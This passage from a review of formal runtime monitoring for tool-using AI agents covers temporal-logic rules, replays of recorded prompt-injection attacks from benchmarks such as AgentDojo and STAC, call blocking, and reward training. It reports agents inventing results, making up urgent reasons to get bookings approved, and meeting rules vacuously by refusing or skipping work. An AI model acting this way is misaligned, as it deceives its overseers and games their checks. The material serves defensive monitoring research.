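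Programs can also have the advantage of more information. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a hand-written checker that could read the application's exact state agreed with people on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a language-model judge working from the action log and screenshots agreed on 95. The judge's missing information explains at least part of this gap.

But a program checks only the rules it was given. The rule checker in *trajectory-judge* enforces eight rules on things like amounts and identity checks. It missed every instance of two types of fault, because no rule specified which tools the agent had to use in which order, and none applied to the agent's final reply.

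*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the checks for each task. The model first breaks the user's request into small questions about the log. A program answers the questions it can from structured data, and the model answers the rest from the relevant part of the log. The model then writes the rules in Dafny, a language for writing programs and proving properties of them, and the Z3 solver determines whether these answers satisfy the rules.

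In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The bookings total $750, which satisfies the budget rule, but they violate the date rule because check-in comes before arrival.

The same example shows how translation can go wrong. The user asked for a hotel stay that starts on the arrival day, but the formal rule only forbids check-in before that day. A hotel booked from 20 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a room for four nights. The solver applied the rule correctly, but it can't detect that the rule is weaker than the request. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to how the language model breaks down the request or extracts facts.

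They compared their method with several judges, including one that could write and run Python. The table gives the average accuracy on logs from seven agents. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judging model throughout.

| Method | Unsafe tool use | Everyday tasks with constraints | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Judge with a structured log | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| Judge that can write Python | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
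| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

Writing code improved on the plain judge by 4 to 9 percentage points, but simply organising the log better also produced most of that gain. The logic monitor's lead over the Python judge probably comes more from its careful breakdown of the audit into small questions than from its ability to prove general claims. Zhou and colleagues argue that Python falls short because it tests particular cases and proves nothing in general. That seems unlikely to explain the gap, because an audit concerns one log, and Python can determine that 750 is less than 800 as reliably as Z3 can. Giving the Python judge the same questions and answers would test whether the breakdown matters more.

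The answer key also weakens the result. It came from a majority vote of three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each judging every log three times. The plain judge was one of those three models, yet it agreed with the vote only about 60–66% of the time, so the verdicts must depend heavily on the prompt or on how the log is presented. Without human labels, it's hard to know how often the panel was right.

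On the deception tasks, where agents may invent results instead of admitting failure, ordinary judges were 78–85% accurate on agents with 7 billion parameters but 62–71% accurate on agents with 72 billion. With FormalJudge, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, even when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the largest agents. The method bases its verdict on actions and their results and ignores the agent's explanations, so a convincing story has less influence. The small judge's success agrees with TRAC's results for small labellers, although Zhou and colleagues' checks are tailored to each task and needn't involve time.

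They also showed agents which checks they had failed and let them try again. After three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 had improved from 70.7% to 99.8% on the safety measure, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 30.8% to 49.4%. This feedback is useful if the checks match what people want. If they don't, as with the Paris hotel, an agent that sees the checks can learn to satisfy them and still get the task wrong.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

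An audit finds a violation after the damage is done. TRAC's third version tries to forecast violations while the agent is still working. At each step, it samples several possible continuations from the agent's own model, looks three steps ahead, and runs the monitor on each one. If 4 of 10 continuations break a rule, the estimated risk is 40%. When the risk exceeds a threshold, the program intervenes in one of three ways:

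- *Resampling* generates five possible outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- *Prompting* adds a reminder of what the threatened rule still requires, taken from the progressed formula. For an unpaid invoice, this would be "eventually pay".
- *Switching* takes the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these interventions in versions of the same three environments, with 40 runs for each method. They report that interventions reduced the rate of violations without significantly reducing task performance. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions did better than no intervention. That last result is weaker than it may appear, because if the interventions had no effect and the four results differed only by chance, at least one of the three would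 still beat the baseline three times out of four. A company would need to choose its intervention first and then test it on new runs.

The forecast also can't predict surprises, because the sampled continuations contain no new input from the environment. Three steps are too few to show that an agent is likely to forget an invoice due in a month. Sampling several continuations at every step also takes much more computation than running the agent once. When a rule forbids a specific call, a program can simply check the call before executing it, as the systems for blocking tool calls do.

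### Harm that appears only across many conversations

TRAC and FormalJudge need a person or model to state the rule, but an auditor may not know in advance what to look for, and the harm may not show in any single run. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic approached this problem after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from somebody testing the site, but the same request repeated thousands of times could come from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately can't distinguish the two.

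Their method first uses a language model to summarise each interaction in a few hundred tokens (the word fragments and image pieces that models process), covering the user's intent and any real-world effects. The original interaction may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions for a person to check before taking action.

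The model is given a list of known harms but is also instructed to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. This let the system catch attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. A temporal formula would have caught them only if someone had written one for that case.

But summaries lose details that rules about order often depend on. The summary "The agent deleted some old files at the user's request" could describe a deletion before or after approval. When Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions, they found 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. These are good scores for deciding what a person should read, but they don't measure how often a summary preserves the order of two particular events.

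The reports on whole patterns of use were harder to evaluate because they contain broader inferences. Reviewers read each report first and, if they agreed that it suggested misuse, read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable. But this procedure mainly tests reports that already looked suspicious, so it is better at identifying false alarms than at finding missed misuse, such as a click farm that looked like ordinary testing in the summaries.

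## Replaying recorded agent runs: what a log must contain

A monitor can read an old log as easily as a live one, so anyone with a collection of recorded runs can test a rule without running an agent. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, did this with runs from three public benchmarks:

- AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*, gives agents office, Slack, travel and banking tasks, hides an attacker's instructions in the data they read, and checks whether they carried out the user's task, the attacker's, or both.
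- STAC contains 483 recorded attacks in which each tool call looks harmless but the last one completes the harm.
- *R-Judge* (2024) contains records of agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe.

Their monitor flagged most of the attacks in the first two benchmarks, but mostly by recognising risky types of action, because the logs contained almost none of the history that the rules referred to.

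### An approval for this file, given today

Kekatos and colleagues used an existing monitor, MonPoly, which checks rules written in metric first-order temporal logic, an extension of LTL. "First-order" means that facts can refer to particular objects, as in approved(o), and that a rule can cover every object o (written ∀o). "Metric" means that the temporal operators can have time limits.

Take the rule that every destructive action needs an earlier approval. With the backward-looking operator "once" from the coffee example, it has at least three versions:

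- Any approval: □(destroy → once approved)
- Same object: □∀o (destroy(o) → once approved(o))
- Same object, within a day: □∀o (destroy(o) → once≤24h approved(o))

Suppose a manager approves the deletion of files A and B at 9:00 on Monday.

| Event | Any approval | Same object | Same object, within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00, agent deletes A | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Monday 11:00, agent deletes C | allowed | violation | violation |
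| Wednesday 9:00, agent deletes B | allowed | allowed | violation |

Ordinary LTL could express the second version only with a separate label and formula for each file, so the designer would have to know all the files in advance.

Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, explain how such a monitor works. For the third version, it keeps a table of approved objects and when each was last approved. At each step it removes approvals more than a day old, adds new ones, and looks up every object the agent has just destroyed. If an object isn't in the table, the monitor reports a violation and names the object. Without a time limit, the table can keep growing with the log, because the agent might still delete any approved file.

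MonPoly can also do arithmetic. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives the example of a bank that limits each customer to $10,000 of withdrawals in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so the monitor reports her name and a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, which is allowed because the withdrawals are 40 days apart. MonPoly doesn't accept open-ended rules about the future, such as "a manager must eventually approve every published report", but it accepts the same rule with a six-day deadline.

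Long logs can be checked. In a study with Google, Basin and colleagues used MonPoly to check 26 billion events from two years of staff access to sensitive systems. Checking each rule took between 2 and 12 hours on 1,000 computers.

### Five general rules

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules, each requiring an approval before one type of risky action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or system. An approval anywhere earlier in the run satisfied the rule, as in the weakest version above.

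TRAC gets its labels from a language model, but here a program labelled each tool call by looking for keywords in the tool's name. The first list of approval keywords included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched every tool with "slack" in its name. Inviting somebody to Slack therefore counted as an approval and silenced all later alarms in that run. Fixing this raised the share of successful Slack attacks that the monitor flagged from 40.3% to 63.9%. After the corrections, the program's labels matched hand-assigned labels for 47 of 54 tools.

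The table gives the main results. The AgentDojo runs come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, working without any defence.

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, final harmful step | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

Across the 22 models with undefended AgentDojo runs, the monitor flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs. STAC contains only attacks, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with its 71.8%. The monitor did badly on R-Judge because the harm there is usually in what the agent wrote, such as unsafe advice, rather than in which tools it used.

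The four AgentDojo environments gave very different results:

| Environment | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the monitor caught nearly every attack but also flagged 19 of the 24 harmless runs. Users of a banking agent often ask it to pay somebody, which is also what many attackers want. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

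An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes in time. In 1,012 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (52.4%), the first alarm came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 342 (17.7%), it came at that call, and in 577 (29.9%) there was no alarm. In STAC, the first alarm came before the final step in only 57 of the 483 attacks.

The 52.4% probably overstates how often the monitor detected an attack early. Any alarm before the harmful call counted as early, but an attacked agent is usually working on the user's task too, and that work can trigger the alarm. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker's transfer comes next, the monitor raises its first alarm at the bill payment. Stopping the agent there would prevent the attack, but it would also mean stopping every agent that tried to pay a bill.

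### Rules about history without a history

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined contains an approval, so "once approved" is false at every step and the rule "destroy only after an approval" becomes "never destroy anything". A list of forbidden keywords would produce the same verdicts. STAC is only slightly better, with approval-like tool calls in 6 of its 483 runs.

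A better search of the logs wouldn't solve the problem. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so they can't approve anything the agent later proposes. STAC's users do send later messages, and 39 of the 483 runs contain language that clearly grants permission, but only three of those approvals came before the harmful step.

For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of them (52.5%), the user clearly gave permission before the agent made a change. About 89% of the runs included a change, so many runs had a change without visible permission, either because the agent didn't ask or because the search missed the user's answer. A rule about approvals could still distinguish some of these runs from others, but τ-bench has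 no attacks, so it can't show whether the rule would catch any. Kekatos and colleagues suggest a new benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

### Known payees and recent consent

The AgentDojo logs do contain some useful history, including the names and account numbers of people the user has dealt with before. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The last call looks equally ordinary in both runs, but a rule can separate them by checking whether the payee is known:

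□∀p (transfer(p) → once known_payee(p))

Their similar rule for emails raises an alarm only if the recipient has not appeared in the user's contacts, calendar or similar records. The table compares each narrower rule with the general rule it replaces. The last column is the share of attacks flagged divided by the share of harmless runs flagged, so a higher number means the rule better separates attacks from harmless runs.

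| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) | 1.80 |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) | 2.92 |
| Office work: any data sent out | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) | 2.79 |
| Office work: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) | 3.61 |

(The banking figures are lower than the earlier ones mainly because each row uses one rule instead of all five.)

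The payee rule removed nearly half of the false alarms in banking and only about 12% of the correct ones. Kekatos and colleagues also pooled harmless runs from many models. The payee rule cleared 75 of 700 banking runs that the general rule had flagged, and the recipient rule cleared 37 of 1,376 office runs. They report that these reductions are highly statistically significant, but a narrower rule can't flag a run that the broader one allows, so the number of flagged runs could not have risen. The better evidence is that the rules removed a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones.

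A ratio of 2.92 is still low for practical use. If one run in a hundred contains a successful attack, only about 3% of the payee rule's alarms will be correct. The rule also flags every first payment to a new supplier, and a recorded approval would help in those cases. Replacing two general rules with their narrower versions in the full set of five reduced the share of harmless runs flagged across all four environments only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because the other rules still raised alarms.

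Checks that depend on history are only as trustworthy as the recorded history.

None of the three benchmarks records clock times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. One rule allows an agent to export data only if somebody gave consent in the last 24 hours. With consent at hour 0, MonPoly allowed an export at hour 12 and flagged one at hour 48. After new consent at hour 50, it allowed an export at hour 60. It also flagged the third use of a device within six hours, and an action that relied on a 40-hour-old authorisation when the limit was eight hours. These tests show that MonPoly applies time limits correctly, but they don't measure how often real agents break them.

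One real example of a consent rule comes from R-Judge, where an agent gave a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without asking the owner. The general rules missed this because "grant" wasn't one of their keywords for a risky action. A rule that requires consent before permanent access flagged the record, but no longer did so when the researchers added consent to it.

### Twelve fields for every event

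Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event. The table pairs each field with an example of a rule that needs it.

| Field | What it records | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | When the event happened | Consent must be less than 24 hours old |
| actor | Who acted | A manager, not the agent, must give the approval |
| tool | Which tool the agent used | Use only the tools allowed for this task |
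| action | What kind of action it was | Every destructive action needs an approval |
| object | What the action affected | The approval must be for the same file |
| recipient | Who received the money or data | Pay only known payees |
| source | Where a piece of information came from | Take account numbers from the bank's records |
| approval_id | Which approval covers the action | Each approval covers only one deletion |
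| session_id | Which session the event belongs to | An approval expires when the session ends |
| state_before | The situation before the action | Start the pump only if the valve is open |
| state_after | The situation after the action | Leave the door locked |
| trust_domain | How far to trust the source | An outsider's message can't authorise a payment |

Current benchmarks record the tool and action. Kekatos and colleagues could identify a recipient in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 58.4% of STAC runs, and an object in about a third of the runs in each. The benchmarks don't record clock times, approval or session identifiers, the situation before and after an action, or how much to trust a source.

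The list lacks at least one necessary field, the amount of a payment. An approval to pay a supplier £50 shouldn't cover a payment of £5,000. Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that an approval should specify every detail that determines the action's effect. In their example, an approval to send an email names the recipient and includes a digital fingerprint of the attachment, which changes if anybody edits the file. A person can still approve several documents at once, as long as the approval lists them all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging the parameters and outputs of tool calls, which would include the amount.

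Kekatos and colleagues consider the twelve fields easy to record because the software that runs the agent has this information when it calls a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), however, describes the origin of information as the part of a log that takes the most resources to record and search at scale. It also notes that fuller logs hold more private data, so designers need to limit access and decide how long to keep them.

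Even a well-formatted log can have missing entries. If a company loses an hour of its approval records, an agent that had permission will look the same as one that didn't. MonPoly would report a violation, since it treats an approval that isn't in the log as one that never happened. Yue Zhao and colleagues argue that the right verdict is "undecidable", unless the auditor knows that the approval records for that period are complete. Basin and colleagues describe a monitor that can return "unknown" and then give a definite verdict if the missing records arrive later.

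The European Union's AI Act will also require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for certain uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Yue Zhao and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approves every external email".

### What a replay can't show

Replaying logs lets researchers test many rules on exactly the same behaviour and check the monitor. On the STAC runs, four programs flagged the same 347 attacks: MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, another group's monitor, and the researchers' own program. This agreement is good evidence that the programs applied the rules correctly, but not that the rules or the keyword labels were right.

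Finding out how an agent would respond to being stopped requires live enforcement, not a replay. An agent that can't send an email might ask for approval, give up, or try another tool. The 29.3% of harmless runs with an alarm is therefore not the share of tasks that would fail. Similarly, attacks succeeded without an alarm in 577 of 6,680 attacked runs (8.6%), but this doesn't predict how many would succeed against a working defence. Attackers might also change their methods once they knew about the monitor.

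When the monitor flags an AgentDojo payment as unapproved, a replay also can't show whether the user would have approved it, because the log contains only the answers the user gave.

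## Blocking and training tool-using agents with rules about order

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) blocked tool calls while seven language models were working, rather than replaying old logs. For each task, they used the same set of rules to score finished runs, block calls during a run, and reward a model in training. Sharing the rules prevents a company from training an agent on one standard and judging it by another.

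### A score made of weighted rules

AgentLTL records each tool call's name, arguments, result and position in the run. Its rules combine the usual temporal operators with ready-made tests, such as whether one tool's first call came before another's. A rule can also apply to every item of a given kind in the run, for example "the agent must process every number in the list".

The benchmark uses arithmetic tools with meaningless names, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. In one task, the agent fetches a list of numbers, calls one tool on each even number and another on each odd number, and gives the results to a third tool that adds them up. A program first carries out the procedure itself. This reference run supplies the right answer and the rules, which fall into six layers:

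| Layer | What a rule in it requires | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | Call the tool for the branch that applies, and never the tool for the other branch | 2 |
| 2. Arguments from the task | Make a call with the values given in the task | 1.5 |
| 3. Whole sequence | Make all the reference calls in the reference order, perhaps with others in between | 4 |
| 4. Pairs | Make one particular call before another | 3 |
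| 5. Counts | Call a tool exactly n times, or never | 3 |
| 6. Exact arguments | Use the exact arguments, including values from earlier results | 1 |

Layers 3 to 5 carry about 73% of the total weight. The exact arguments count for little because one early arithmetic mistake can make every later argument wrong. The score of a run is

compliance = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules).

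Suppose an agent has to look up which file a customer wants removed, get approval, and delete the file. Four rules apply, with weights from the table:

- Look up the file before deleting anything (3).
- Get approval before deleting anything (3).
- Delete exactly once (3).
- Delete the file that the lookup returned (1).

An agent that deletes the right file and asks for approval afterwards breaks only the second rule, so it scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. An agent that follows the whole procedure but deletes the wrong file scores 0.9, although the customer would probably consider that mistake worse.

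Each rule has less effect on the score as the list grows. In one benchmark task the weights add up to 46.5, so a run that breaks a single pair rule still scores 0.94. A huge weight on the approval rule would prevent this, but then the score would hardly reflect the other rules. The designer can instead keep vital rules out of the sum, as Adalat and Belardinelli did by cancelling all other rewards when a run broke one safety rule.

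### Which rules can justify a block

Before a call runs, the program adds it to the run so far and checks the rules. A rule justifies blocking the call only if no continuation of the run could satisfy that rule, which is also when TRAC reports *violated*.

| Rule | When a monitor can know that the run has broken it |
|---|---|
| Never call the forbidden tool | When the agent proposes the call |
| Get approval before deleting | When the agent proposes a deletion without approval |
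| Cite within two steps of searching | When two steps have passed without a citation |
| Call the tool exactly three times | At a fourth call, but a missing third call shows only at the end |
| Cite at some point after each search | Only at the end |

Elkoussy and Perez compared three settings. In the first, the agent worked without interference. In the second, *block-and-warn*, the program blocked a call that broke a rule and explained why, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, *soft-block*, the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Each model made 360 runs per setting. The table gives average compliance, then the percentage of runs with the right answer.

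| Model | No interference | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 / 33% | 0.72 / 30% | 0.62 / 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 / 51% | 0.96 / 91% | 0.88 / 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 / 43% | 0.83 / 40% | 0.80 / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 56% | 0.87 / 79% | 0.53 / 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 / 99% | 0.90 / 84% | 0.94 / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 94% | 0.82 / 71% | 0.74 / 64% |
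| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 / 83% | 0.89 / 77% | 0.72 / 60% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. It also raised average accuracy by about two percentage points, but only because two models improved a lot while the other five got worse. Soft-block lowered accuracy for all seven, and for three of them it gave the lowest compliance of any setting.

Ending a run hurts because the agent can no longer recover or give an answer, and it breaks every rule that requires a call it hadn't yet made. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 65% of the branching checks without interference but only 21% under soft-block. A branching rule requires a call to the right tool, so an agent whose run ends early can fail it without having chosen the wrong branch.

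Many of the blocked calls were probably harmless. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed the whole-sequence rule only 15% of the time but gave the right answer 94% of the time. The rules come from one reference run, so an agent that handles the list in another order, or makes several calls at once, can break them and still get the right total.

The program also seems to have blocked more calls than its published definition allows. A whole-sequence rule requires only that the reference calls appear in order somewhere in the run, so the agent can always satisfy it later by starting again. The same is true of a rule that requires some call with certain arguments. Neither kind of rule can therefore justify a block, yet together they produced about 92% of the blocks under block-and-warn. The program must have used a stricter test, perhaps blocking any call that departed from the reference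 run.

Blocking can interfere much less with permitted requests when it targets only definite violations. Xiao and colleagues tested their monitor, ContrAgent, on customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. It rejects a call only if the call permanently breaks a rule, and it can tell the agent what to do first. With ContrAgent, the agent correctly left 98% of forbidden requests undone, up from 32%, while its success on permitted requests barely changed, from 91% to 90%. With the rules in its instructions instead, the agent left 94% of forbidden requests undone but succeeded on only 64% of permitted ones. When a language-model judge checked every call, success on permitted requests fell to 24%.

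### Making the agent choose another call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system that steps in while the agent is still writing a call. Before a completed call is executed, a program adds it to the record of the run and uses the Z3 solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If none could, the program discards the call and the model writes another. With an open model, the program can back up to the start of the call and resume from there. With a commercial model, it has to send the whole prompt again. If the model keeps failing, the program records an error instead of executing anything.

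Agent-C's rules can also depend on the tools' data. One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has identified the user, and only if the order belongs to that user.

Kamath and colleagues proved that Agent-C never allows a call that would make it impossible for a run to satisfy the rules. This guarantee covers only the formal rules, and it doesn't ensure that the agent finishes. If the agent stops while a required call is outstanding, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error.

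In tests on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, every run with Agent-C followed the rules. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 93% of retail runs and 70% of airline runs, and Qwen3-32B in 38% and 35%. The next table gives the share of runs in which the agent both followed the rules and completed the task.

| Model | Retail, alone | Retail, with Agent-C | Airline, alone | Airline, with Agent-C |
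|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

These figures are more informative than the perfect compliance, which the method should produce by design. Even with Agent-C, Claude followed the rules but did not complete the task in more than half of the airline runs.

Agent-C also prevented users from getting the agent to break the rules. In 17 retail tasks where users tried this, Claude carried out the harmful request, such as sending a refund to a different account, 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Agent-C slowed ordinary tasks, which took Qwen3-32B 480 seconds each with it and 333 without it.

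### Telling the agent what remains to be done

An agent that learns only that a call is forbidden may not know what to do next. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a travel-booking task. The user asked for business class on a short flight without giving an urgent reason, which the company's manual requires. A guard called AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. In another task, a guard that relied on a language-model judge misread the manual and blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups.

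MENTOR keeps a list of *open duties*, things the agent still has to do. The booking becomes a duty as soon as the user asks for it. MENTOR represents the rules as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. At each position, it marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress on an open duty. When it blocks the business-class booking, it suggests the same flight in economy. When a permitted call leaves a duty open, MENTOR adds a reminder and suggests a useful next call.

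MENTOR also blocks the agent from declaring the task finished while an obligation is unmet. No prefix of a trajectory can show that such an obligation has been violated, since the agent could still meet it later. MENTOR can enforce it anyway because declaring the task finished is itself a call. In one set of tests, however, MENTOR let the agent stop after 25 calls regardless of what remained to be done.

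With an open model, MENTOR can also change next-token probabilities, setting them to zero for tokens that could only lead to forbidden tools and raising them for tokens that continue a useful call. This helped most with Llama 3.1, a small model that often did not follow written advice.

Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. Across four sets of tasks, written advice raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate by 14 to 27 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 3 to 14. On a set of banking tasks, Llama 3.1's success rate rose from 0% to 76%.

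The comparison with AgentSpec gives some evidence that guidance helps beyond blocking, because both guards used rules generated by the same procedure. On office-operations tasks, Gemma 4 succeeded 51% of the time without a guard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. Each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gap between AgentSpec and MENTOR could be chance. Anand and colleagues didn't test Agent-C, and the two projects used different tasks and measures, so their results don't show which system is better.

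MENTOR's results depend heavily on which language model translates the manual into rules. An agent based on Qwen3 completed 64% of the operations tasks in all three attempts when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and 34% when a Claude Sonnet model did.

### Training on the compliance score

Blocking leaves the model itself unchanged. To change it, Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 examples from 15 simplified procedures, most of them three to seven calls long. They used an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the algorithm made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

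0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × e^(−d).

The answer term is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The distance d is the total weight of the edits needed to turn the agent's list of calls into the reference run. Adding, removing or replacing a call counts as 1, and correcting a call's arguments counts as 0.5. If the agent makes one unnecessary call and gives one necessary call the wrong arguments, d is 1.5 and e^(−d) is about 0.22.

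| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two procedures left out of training (39 tasks) | 62.8% | 80.3% | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures with renamed tools (39 tasks) | 64.7% | 77.2% | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark (360 runs) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 13.4% | 57.2% |

The paper's headline gains, 38 points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance, come from the first row. The accuracy gain corresponds to 18 correct answers out of 39 instead of 3. With renamed tools, accuracy rose by the same amount but compliance rose by only 12.5 points. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls per run fell from about 50 to 9, because the untrained model often cycled through its tools without making progress.

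The model clearly learned something more general than a list of tool names, but the experiment doesn't show that it learned this from the temporal rules. A quarter of the reward was for correct answers, which could account for much of the gain in accuracy. Another quarter was for matching the reference run, which also trains the model to follow the right order.

The distance term may even teach order more strongly than the rules do. Suppose an attempt gets the right answer but swaps two neighbouring calls. The edit distance is 2, so the distance term falls from 0.25 to 0.03. If the swap breaks one sequence rule and one pair rule in a task with a total weight of 46.5, the compliance term falls only from 0.5 to 0.42. The distance term penalises the swap nearly three times as much.

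An ablation, which repeats the training with one part of the reward removed, could settle this, but Elkoussy and Perez report none. They point out that all three terms improved together during training, which makes it unlikely that the model was exploiting the compliance score alone. But terms built from the same reference run would tend to rise together whichever one caused the improvement. The experiment also used only one base model.

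*GLARE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closer to isolating the effect of a temporal reward. Its method turns the events of a run into symbols, writes LTL formulas about them and compiles the formulas into automata. The agent earns rewards as the automata change state, much as it would with a reward machine. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the method's success rate was 12.1% above GRPO's. It also beat rewards from a language-model judge by 8.1%, using 15% as much computation as the judge. These results support using automata to guide learning, but they measure task completion, not whether the agent followed a required procedure.

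### Rules that an agent can meet by avoiding their trigger

The rule □(search → ◇cite) requires a citation after every search. An agent that never searches satisfies it, and logicians say that the rule then holds *vacuously*.

During an audit this is a blind spot, but in training it creates an incentive. Suppose an agent searches in a fraction p of its runs and, when it does, cites the result a fraction c of the time. Its average score on the rule is

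1 − p(1 − c).

If p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the score is 0.19. The agent can raise it to 1 by always citing (c = 1) or by never searching (p = 0), and the reward doesn't favour either. Not searching is often easier, since it saves work. (This is separate from the incentives to plan ahead that come from rewarding whole runs.)

Elkoussy and Perez saw a similar effect when they asked models where certain functions were defined in 16 software projects. Their rule required every name in the answer to appear in a file the agent had read. A refusal contains no names, so it passes. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from what it had read or say it didn't know, the share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Only 3.4% of all answers were both correct and supported by the files, and most of the other passing answers were refusals.

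The remedy is to add rules that require the call itself. In Agent-C, *After* and *Before* apply only if their trigger occurs, while *Seq* requires both of two calls to happen, in a given order.

| Rule | Agent does neither | Agent only searches | Agent searches, then cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| *After*: every search needs a later citation | met | broken | met |
| *Before*: every citation needs an earlier search | met | met | met |
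| *Seq*: search, then cite | broken | broken | met |

Elkoussy and Perez warn that a model trained only on compliance could "trivially produce empty or near-empty traces". Their own rules in AgentLTL largely prevent this, since an empty run satisfies only the rules that forbid a tool. Even the ordinary "before" rule fails if either call is missing, and the count rules require an exact number of calls. The warning applies more to rules of the form "whenever this happens, do that", which are common in company policies.

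But AgentLTL can require exact calls only because every task comes with a reference run. In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance how many searches a question needs. Some calls should also be conditional. If the manager refuses approval, the agent shouldn't delete the file, so the designer has to write the rule as "delete the file or report the refusal". The agent can then satisfy the rule by inventing a refusal, unless a trusted record shows what the manager decided. In Anand and colleagues' tests, unguarded agents often made up an urgent reason to get a business-class booking through.

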